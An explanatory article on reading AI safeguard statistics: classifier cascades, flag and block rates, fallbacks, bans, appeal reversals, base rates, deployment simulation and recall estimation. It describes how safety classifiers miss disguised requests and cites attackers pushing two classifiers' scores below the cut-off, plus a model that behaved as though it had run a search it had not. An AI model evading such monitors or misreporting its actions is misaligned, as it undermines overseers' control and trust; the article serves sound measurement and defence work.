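# Reading flag rates, bans and appeal reversals as evidence about safeguards against AI misuse

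## What do flag rates, block rates, bans and reversals count?

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), try to keep people from using them to do harm, such as writing malware or working on a biological weapon. They train the models to decline such requests and run classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that score the traffic between users and the model for signs of misuse. When a score is high, the company may stop the response, pass the request to a less capable model or, after a closer look, ban the account. Users can appeal a ban. The companies publish some of the resulting figures, such as the share of traffic the classifiers flag or the number of bans reversed on appeal.

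Flag rates, block rates, bans and reversals all count what a company's own system did. They resemble arrest figures, which rise when crime rises but also when a city hires more police. Interpreting them requires knowing where each count comes from, which is easiest to see by following a single request from the moment someone sends it.

### Two classifiers and a threshold

When a user asks Claude about a virus, the classifiers check more than the typed question. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's help page for one of its strongest models, they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Even a document the user only attached can trigger them.

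Running a strong classifier over every exchange would be expensive, so developers put a cheap one in front. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a cascade, which Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cheap part is a linear probe: a weighted sum over numbers that Claude computes internally anyway while it writes its answer, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. When the probe's score passes a set level, the exchange goes on to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that the team trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two scores and refuses if the result is high enough. In a month-long trial that began in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic onward and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, roughly one in 110 of the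 escalated exchanges. (Would have, because this was a shadow deployment: the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it.)

So two numbers could already be called a flag rate, and they differ by a factor of about a hundred. It is clearer to call the probe's work escalation and keep *flag* for the final decision that a request, a response or an account may break a policy. The *flag rate* is the number of flags divided by everything scanned. Cunningham and colleagues use "flag rate" and "refusal rate" for the same 0.05%, which works in their system because every flag leads to a refusal, but in other systems a flag often doesn't.

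Neither number includes the harmful exchanges that the probe let through. Those exchanges never reach the second classifier, so the cascade cannot catch more than the probe does, and each further stage loses a little more. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), a paper from another field, gives the arithmetic for a chain of ten classifiers. If each passes on 95% of what it should catch and 52% of what it should not, the chain catches about 60% of the targets and raises false alarms on about 0.14% of the rest. People complain about false alarms, but a user whose harmful request got through has no reason to report it.

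The system flags anything that scores above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent requests. Developers choose it with the resulting rate in mind. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two of these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. A flag rate therefore depends on both the chosen threshold and the traffic.

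### What follows a flag

A *block* stops the response, while a *fallback* sends the request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1 currently fall back to Claude Opus 5 on biology and chemistry and to the older Opus 4.8 on offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked. A flag can also lead to a milder response than a block or a fallback. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects misuse such as spam, so that the model answers more carefully.

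The same classifier can also produce quite different block rates in two products. In Anthropic's own apps, a flag automatically triggers a switch to another model unless the user has turned this off. Developers who reach Claude through the API, the interface for other software, have to set up the switch themselves, and until they do, their users get a plain refusal instead.

Fallbacks are hard to count. Once a conversation has fallen back through the API, later requests in it can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, notes that these later turns carry no fallback marker, because no model declined them. The usage record still shows which model answered, but a count of declines would include only one even if the user received twenty answers from the weaker model. The same question can also be counted more than once. If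 a user switches back to Fable with the original question still in the conversation, that text may trigger another fallback, and Opus may then block the request too.

Besides being stopped by a classifier, a request can be refused by the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company also ran classifiers that rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries a label that software can read, whereas the model's own refusal is ordinary text. To count the model's own refusals, a person or another model has to read the replies. If a company trains its model to decline more often, the model may refuse requests that the classifiers used to stop. The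 block rate would then drop even though people were making the same requests.

Users can report a wrongful downgrade only if they notice it. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said Claude would now tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

### From the response to the account

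Blocks and fallbacks happen while the user waits. Companies also search the traffic afterwards, and this offline monitoring can find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic has one model summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level misuse, such as an automated influence operation in which each message looks innocent. It also compares account activity with usual patterns and with outside reports about attackers. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Offline monitoring cannot take back an answer, but it can support a measure that flag counts don't provide, *violation prevalence*, which is the share of outputs received by users that break a policy. Reviewers estimate it by judging a sample of those outputs.

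Flags also accumulate against accounts. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business customer gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. One restriction can therefore affect a single person or a company of thousands.

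With GPT-5.6, in mid-2026, OpenAI warned that after a run of risky requests from an account, it might put additional checks on every request the account made to certain models, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. A count of checks would include all of these. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about the checks does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

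Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes break its usage policy, and it warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds. It bans accounts for repeated violations, but also for breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve, which may involve no misuse of the model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) names user reports as a second source of cases, alongside classifiers, at least for the features that the EU law covers. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic combines these bans in one total, 11.4 million for January to June 2026, and publishes no count of flags, blocks, warnings or active accounts beside it.

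A banned user can appeal through a form. The *reversal rate* is the share of appeals that end with the ban lifted. Anthropic reported 42,000 reversals and 398,000 appeals for the same half-year, a rate of about 10.6%. This rate excludes users who never appealed, whether because the ban was fair or because they thought the form wasn't worth the trouble. It also excludes blocked requests, for which the usual remedy is a feedback button.

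### Right flags and wrong flags

Judging a classifier requires knowing which requests were really harmful, then sorting all requests into four groups. In this invented example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 |

The *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags, which is 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, which is 900 out of 1,899, or about 47%. The last two are easy to confuse. This classifier flags only one in a thousand harmless requests, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. The flag rate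 is 0.19%, the only one of these figures that a company can calculate from its logs alone. For the others, someone has to judge whether requests are harmful, including requests that weren't flagged.

The precision of the same flags can be high or low depending on whether the reviewer judges them by the developer's rules or by whether the requests were legitimate. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on written rules about which content is in scope. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the scope includes dual-use research (work that could serve medicine or a weapon) as well as plainly harmful requests. The classifier also deliberately blocks what Anthropic calls a *safety margin* of requests that are very probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past it. If a virologist who needs to grow a pathogen for a vaccine gets a fallback, that outcome is correct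 under Anthropic's rules, but for the virologist it is an *over-refusal*, meaning that the system refused, blocked or downgraded a legitimate request.

The same request may also be blocked for one customer and answered for another. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic blocks both prohibited activities, such as writing ransomware, and dual-use security work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a way for verified professionals to have the dual-use blocks lifted.

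### Requests, sessions and accounts

A rate also needs a unit. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, as in the table, and the flags are independent of one another. A session of 50 harmless requests then has a 95.1% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of passing without a flag, so 4.9% of such sessions are flagged at least once. In general, the share of sessions with a flag is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate per request and *n* is the number of requests. For accounts that send 1,000 harmless requests in a month, the share is 63%. A company could therefore truthfully report that the same classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, 4.9% of sessions or 63% of accounts.

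Independence is a rough assumption. Someone who spends an afternoon on toxicology will probably draw several flags, while most people draw none, and this clustering lowers the share of sessions with a flag. That share would be 0.1% if every flag fell in a session where all 50 requests were flagged, and 5% if no session had more than one flag. The true share is somewhere in between, and the rate per request is not enough to determine it.

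The published figures use different units. Anthropic announced at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, while the rate in the trial by Cunningham and colleagues was 0.05% of requests. If a session has 50 requests and flags are independent, 0.05% of requests is about 2.5% of sessions, which accounts for most of the apparent hundredfold difference in strictness. The rest may well come from the wider coverage of Fable's classifiers, which at launch covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry.

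Even in a single unit, very different safeguards can have the same flag rate. Imagine another classifier that also flags 1,899 of the million requests in the table, but only 100 of the harmful ones and 1,799 harmless ones. Its flag rate is still 0.19%, but its recall is 10% instead of 90%. Changes in the rate over time are also hard to interpret. A falling rate may mean that fewer people attempt misuse because they expect to be caught (*deterrence*), that as many people attempt it but the classifiers miss more of them (*evasion*), or that people attempting misuse have moved to another service (*displacement*).

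## How common are harmful requests, and what does a flag rate say about them?

The invented table in the previous section had 1,000 harmful requests in a million. Serious misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, is probably much rarer than that, and the rarer it is, the less likely a flagged request is to be harmful. Suppose only 100 requests in a million are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%, and the classifier still has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 47% to about 8%.

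### Why rare misuse makes most flags wrong

Every flag lands on either a harmful request or a harmless one, so the flag rate is the sum of two parts:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

With the numbers above, flagged misuse makes up 0.01% × 90%, or 0.009%, of all requests, and false alarms make up almost 0.1%, so the flag rate is 0.109%. If all misuse stopped, the rate would fall only to 0.1%.

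The right-hand side is also the denominator of Bayes' theorem, through which the argument entered computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick.

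Axelsson's computer example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate in the example above, only about 2% would be real. Recall matters much less: at the lower false-alarm rate, cutting it from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of these systems. He also expected a security officer to stop taking alarms seriously once half of them were false, but he based this on studies of people running power stations and paper mills because nobody had done the experiment in computer security.

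AI companies can tolerate lower precision than that officer could, because a block is automatic and takes up no investigator's time, though the user doesn't get an answer. The arithmetic is the same in both settings, and the main gap in the evidence is the base rate. Axelsson had to assume his because reliable figures on attempted break-ins were hard to find.

He makes the opposite point about requests that aren't flagged. In the running example, the classifier leaves 998,910 requests unflagged, and 10 of them are harmful. A company could truthfully announce that 99.999% of the traffic it let through was harmless. But the figure would be 99.99% even if the classifier never flagged anything, because that share of all requests is harmless.

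### Working backwards from a flag rate

A developer knows its flag rate and would like to know the base rate. Solving the equation for it gives:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The top line subtracts the flags that would appear if everyone were harmless, and the bottom line corrects for the misuse that the classifier missed. With the right inputs, it recovers the base rate of 1 in 10,000 exactly. With slightly wrong ones, it can be badly off. Here is what it returns for the same flag rate of 0.109% under different assumptions:

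| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated harmful requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 0.10% | 45% | 2.0 |

Using a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% doubles the estimated number of harmful requests, and using 0.11% makes it negative. Recall would have to be wrong by half to change the estimate as much. The calculation subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, and the two are almost equal, so a small error in either is large compared with the difference between them. Estimating how many people have a disease that affects 10% of them doesn't have this problem. If the test has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, mistakenly entering the false-positive rate as 0.9% moves the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

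To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points either way, a developer needs to run the classifier on roughly 380,000 requests known to be harmless. Estimating the base rate to within 20% takes about 12 million. Someone also has to check that these requests are harmless without relying on the classifier. If the developer instead uses ordinary traffic and assumes all of it is harmless, the measured "false-positive rate" is just the flag rate, and the estimator returns a base rate of zero.

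Chance also adds noise. Even if the false-positive rate and recall were known exactly, the number of flags in a million requests would vary by about 65 either way, which could put the estimate anywhere from 28 to 172 harmful requests instead of 100. A large company can reduce this uncertainty to about 7% by counting flags over a hundred million requests, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error in the assumed false-positive rate.

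A flag rate sets a ceiling on misuse if the recall is known. In the December 2025 trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's system would have refused 0.05% of requests. If its recall on live traffic were 90% (a figure chosen only for illustration), at most one request in 1,800 could have been harmful under its rules, even if every refusal were correct. The flag rate is also consistent with any lower rate of misuse. About 90% of the refusals would have been right if 5 requests in 10,000 were harmful, but fewer than 2% would have been if only 1 in 100,000 were.

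### Regenerating the last reply

A developer can also label a sample of conversations directly, without relying on flags. OpenAI does this in deployment simulation, a method it uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

The team picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model write the next reply. If someone asked the old model for a cruel message about a classmate, for example, the new model responds to the same request. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any important ones. A grader, another AI model with written instructions for a single category such as harassment, then reads each conversation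 and decides whether the final reply falls into that category. The share of replies it marks is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a family of three models. OpenAI estimates that the graders would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies as harassment. Disallowed sexual content rose to 0.07% of replies, from 0.05% with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Bad replies on mental health, a category that includes encouraging a user's delusions, fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other statistically significant changes in disallowed content. It used a lenient test, with a significance level of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change could appear significant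 by chance.

OpenAI also checked how faithful the simulation was by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and comparing the new replies with the originals. In the median category, the simulated rate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. This tests only whether the simulated environment behaves like the real one. A forecast can also be wrong because people bring different requests to the new model.

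When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with rates measured after release, the errors were larger, averaging a factor of 1.75 across three models. With an error of that size, the harassment rate for Sol could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they forecast 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000 and later measured 63.4. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

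For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one, partly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation gave the closer estimate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The checks after release also produced a series of rates measured on real conversations, and such measurements are rarer than forecasts. The figures below are violations per 100,000 replies, from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

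| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
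| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

For GPT-5.4, these nine categories add up to at most 0.27% of replies, or less if some replies fall into more than one category. The differences between columns are hard to interpret because Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates weekly and found that, in a typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release.

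A change in the measuring method can shift the rate even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would count as harassment. Less than three months later, in July, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. Most of that drop is probably an artefact of changes OpenAI made to its simulation between the two estimates. The company warns that the older estimates are not comparable, and when it ran both models through the new version, it found no significant difference in harassment.

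The graders are also classifiers, so the base-rate argument applies to them. If a grader wrongly marked one harmless reply in 20,000, it would produce 5 false violations per 100,000, more than half of the 8.6. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It found one such problem in a separate set of difficult test conversations, where GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on hate. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

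### From bad replies to harmful requests

All of these rates count replies, so converting them into a base rate of requests requires knowing how often the model refuses. If it refuses 99 of every 100 requests for harassment, then 8.6 bad replies per 100,000 would come from about 860 such requests. If it refuses 9 in 10, they would come from only 86. The number of bad replies can also change while the requests stay the same. When OpenAI gave both models the same past conversations, the newer one broke the rule on sexual content 40% more often.

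The simulated rates also differ from violation prevalence because they exclude the effect of the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. For this reason, OpenAI expected the real rates for GPT-5.5 to be lower.

The sample also leaves out some users and traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and excluded conversations with images or other media. Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that came through the API or OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to opt out of data sharing, and an attacker who runs a script through the API would not appear in these figures. How much this matters is unknown because the method doesn't examine the excluded traffic.

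Very rare misuse would be hard to measure even if nobody opted out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which can reduce the data needed if the suspicious group contains most of the real cases. None of their categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, the subjects of the strictest classifiers, so the published simulations provide no base rate for either.

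### Public collections of conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so they often rely on conversations that people agreed to make public. WildChat contains chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consenting to publication. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from about the same time, contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try different models.

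Both are now mainly of historical interest as evidence of how common harmful requests are. People who know others may read their chats might avoid sensitive subjects, while people trying a free chatbot might test its limits for fun. These biases have opposite effects, and it is hard to say which is stronger. OpenAI also says people now use AI quite differently than a few years ago.

WildChat is still useful for rough estimates of how often models misbehave. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of its conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The rates of misbehavior in these replies differed from those on real ChatGPT traffic by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%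 for guessing. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a problem that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a hundred thousand, but they can't detect a 40% increase.

Anthropic's results with weapons classifiers are consistent with this. For the two systems whose thresholds it had set on WildChat, the refusal rates on that collection were about 1.4 and 2.6 times the rates in live traffic.

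### What counts as harmful?

Another recent estimate of the harassment rate comes from Cisco, which sells software that monitors other companies' AI systems. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use a base rate of 0.88% of conversations, which they computed from production traffic. That is about a hundred times OpenAI's 8.6 per 100,000 replies. The traffic may differ, and a conversation has more chances to contain harassment than a single reply, but much of the gap may also come from what each company counts as harassment.

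Berlin and Swanda label *intent*, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, separately from *content*, meaning harmful material anywhere in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the conversation shows intent but contains no harmful content. If a user innocently asks for a summary of an online forum and the summary repeats abuse directed at a real person, the conversation contains harmful content even though the user meant no harm. OpenAI's simulation checks only the final reply, so it would miss the first case and might count the second. A company needs to count intent to learn how many people attempt misuse, and content to learn what harmful material its model produces.

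A company that has chosen one of the two still has to define the category. Most published definitions are a sentence or two long. OpenAI's definition of harassment for its moderation tool covers harassing language towards "any target". Cisco's rules require a real target, personal hostility and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. Under Cisco's rules, a fake bomb threat with no identifiable victim doesn't count as harassment, although it may well belong in another category.

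To test how much the definition matters, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing AI models, under six definitions of each category. Four definitions came from published sources, one was a paragraph of their own, and one was what they call a constitution, a detailed rulebook with worked examples and decisions on borderline cases. (The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.) For hate speech, the definitions and a set of human labels agreed closely, with 3 to 20 disagreements per 1,000 conversations. For non-violent crime, the definitions disagreed with each other on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on which two were compared.

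Much of this arose because a short definition leaves some cases open, such as whether asking how to download a copyrighted film for free counts as a non-violent crime. It does under Cisco's rules, but three of the four human annotators who were given those rules did not count it. The test set contained about a hundred similar requests, roughly a quarter of the total, so the decision on piracy alone could change the share labelled "crime" by about 25 percentage points.

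HarmBench consists of difficult cases by design, so it overstates how often different definitions would produce different labels on ordinary traffic. Berlin and Swanda therefore repeated the exercise on WildChat, this time comparing different models using the same definition. They labelled 200 suspicious and 1,000 apparently harmless conversations for each category, then weighted the results to match how rare harm is in production. Given only the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave different labels for harassment to 47.2 of every 1,000 conversations. At least one model must therefore have marked 24 or more per 1,000 as harassment, nearly three times the base rate of about 9 per 1,000 (0.88%). With the full constitution, the labels differed in 1.5 per 1,000.

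The paper's introduction goes further and claims that small differences in definition "swing flag rates by an order of magnitude". The experiments don't quite show that, because they measure how often labels disagree and don't report the flag rate under each definition. But they make the claim easy to believe, because most of the improvement came from explicit exceptions, such as fiction without a real victim, hostility towards the AI itself and security questions that a defender might also ask. Each of these can be common in ordinary chats, and a short definition leaves every reader to decide whether it counts.

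Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. The first version of Cisco's harassment rules excluded political criticism, and on HarmBench it missed 65% of what the human annotators considered harassment. Seventeen of the 26 missed cases were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. Cisco then revised the rules several times, changing nothing else, and the share missed fell to 48%.

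*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons people disagree about harm. Annotators sometimes misapply the task, for example by judging the request when they should be judging the reply. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and sometimes people have different values, as they do about sexual content. Better instructions can help with the first two problems, but when values differ, a company has to choose which view to adopt.

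*PluriHarms* (2026) measures such disagreement using 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts. It records both how harmful people found each prompt and how far they agreed. The project looked for prompts that divide people, so the ratings can help explain why people disagree, but they don't show how often people would disagree about ordinary requests.

The base rate, recall and false-positive rate in the flag-rate equation all depend on the definition of "harmful", but changing that definition afterward doesn't change which requests were flagged. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 false flags in the standing example are security questions that could help either an attacker or a defender. If the company reclassifies these as harmful, precision rises from 8% to 36%, while the flag rate stays at 0.109%.

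Cisco's experiment also left questions like these unsettled. Even when given the full constitution, three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda reviewed a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most were ambiguous. A different rule in the document supported each model's answer, and a human could choose between the answers only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

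## How are precision and recall measured on live traffic?

Once a company has defined what it counts as harmful, it can measure precision by having people judge a random sample of flags. In the running example, where 100 of every million requests are harmful, the classifier flags about 1,090 requests per million, 90 of them correctly. One person could review 500 of these flags in a few days and would find about 41 harmful requests, which puts precision between 6% and 11% with 95% confidence.

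Recall also depends on the 10 harmful requests per million that the classifier missed, which are scattered among 998,910 unflagged requests. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests has only a 3% chance of containing any of them, so finding none proves little. If a share *p* of unflagged requests were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 1 in 1,000. (This is the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) At 95% confidence, a sample with no harmful requests therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1,000 per million. With 90 harmful requests caught, recall could still be anything from 8% to 100%.

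A larger sample improves the estimate, but slowly. To estimate the number of misses to within 50%, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million unflagged requests. At a minute each, that would take one reviewer roughly 13 years of full-time work.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which hardly affect precision but can badly distort an estimate of recall. Suppose they wrongly judge one harmless request in 10,000 to be harmful. This makes almost no difference among the 1,000 false flags, but among the unflagged requests it adds 100 harmless requests to the 10 real misses, so a recall of 90% appears to be 45%. A company also can't assume that human reviewers are right when they disagree with a machine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a check in which people agreed with an automated fact-checker on 75% of claims. When researchers looked at the disagreements, the fact-checker tended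 to have found more real errors than the people had.

Companies therefore estimate recall indirectly. They can search the unflagged traffic where misses are most likely, or write harmful requests themselves and count how many the classifier catches.

### Searching where misses are likely

An obvious place to look for missed requests is just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed requests score in a band that holds 1% of the traffic. Reviewers who read all 10,000 requests in that band would find the 8, whereas a random sample of 10,000 requests would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a miss.

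Reviewing this band finds misses with little effort, but only those the classifier was already unsure about. If reviewers check only the band, they estimate recall at 90 out of 98, or 92%, which is close to the true figure. If attackers then find a disguise that gets 50 more harmful requests per million through with low scores, the estimate stays at 92% while true recall falls to 60%.

The standard remedy is to sample low-scoring traffic too, at a lower rate, and give each miss found there more weight. If reviewers read 1% of that traffic, each miss counts as 100 misses. The method is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. In the original example, the sample would usually contain neither of the two low-scoring misses. If it contained one, the estimated number of misses would jump from 8 to 108 and estimated recall would drop from 92% to 45%.

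A company can also run a stronger detector over stored traffic. This detector doesn't have to be fast enough for live use, and it can examine a whole account or use what the company has since learned about an attack. If it flags one harmless request in a thousand, reviewers have about 1,000 extra flags to read per million requests, which is manageable. But it finds only the misuse it can recognise. If it finds 6 of the 10 misses, the company will estimate recall at 94%. Every confirmed miss lowers the estimate, so the result is an upper limit on recall.

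How far the true value falls below that ceiling depends on whether the detectors share weaknesses, and they probably do because of how developers build them. Cunningham and colleagues trained the linear probe in their cascade on scores from a larger classifier. If the larger classifier gave a disguised request a low score, the probe learned to do the same.

### Estimating the total from two detectors

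Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch carries a mark. The same arithmetic works with two detectors. Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful requests, detector B finds 60, and 48 of these are the same requests. B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all harmful requests, then its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

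estimated total = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

A's recall would then be 80%. Together the detectors found 92 different requests, so the company can estimate, without seeing them, that both missed another 8.

The weak assumption is that B does as well on the requests A missed as on those A found. Suppose there are 50 more harmful requests, disguised in a way that neither detector catches. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and A's recall is 53%.

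Whenever the requests that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, their finds overlap too much and the estimated total is too low, even if both detectors catch some of the hard requests. For example, suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 plain requests and 20 of 100 disguised ones, while detector B finds 80 and 10. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will have about 74 finds in common. The estimated total is then 110 × 90 ÷ 74, or about 134 instead of 200, and A's recall appears to be 82% instead of 55%.

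False alarms have the opposite effect. A harmless request that only one detector flags raises that detector's total without raising the overlap, so reviewers have to confirm that each flagged request is misuse before counting it.

The best pair is two detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, and two separate classifiers ranked the same attempted attacks. The probe's rankings agreed less with a separate classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. A company would therefore do better to pair the probe with one of the separate classifiers, though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

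*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested how often a second classifier catches attacks designed to fool the first. Of 49 attack prompts that one classifier scored as safe, a second flagged 37 (75.5%) and a third flagged 46 (93.9%). With so few prompts, the true value of the lower rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 85%. An attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers did better, ending with both scores below the usual cut-off on 11 of 20 prompts. Attackers can therefore create the shared blind spots that make a two-detector estimate too low.

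### Using requests known to be harmful

If a company writes the harmful requests itself, it knows how many there are. Of 300 such requests, a classifier with 90% recall should flag about 270, and the margin of error on the recall estimate is only 3 or 4 percentage points. But this estimate is for the company's own requests, and people who are misusing the model may write quite different ones.

A test is probably too easy if an AI model generated its requests from the same written rules used to produce the classifier's training data. A test built from the requests of *red-teamers*, people a company recruits to attack its own system, may be harder than ordinary misuse, since most people who ask for something harmful don't spend thirty hours disguising the request. It can also be too easy if the red-teamers attacked an older system and the company has since trained the classifier against their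 methods.

Choosing requests after seeing how a model handles them introduces another bias. OpenAI built its benchmark of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A new model can look better than the old ones on this benchmark partly because OpenAI chose cases where the old ones did poorly.

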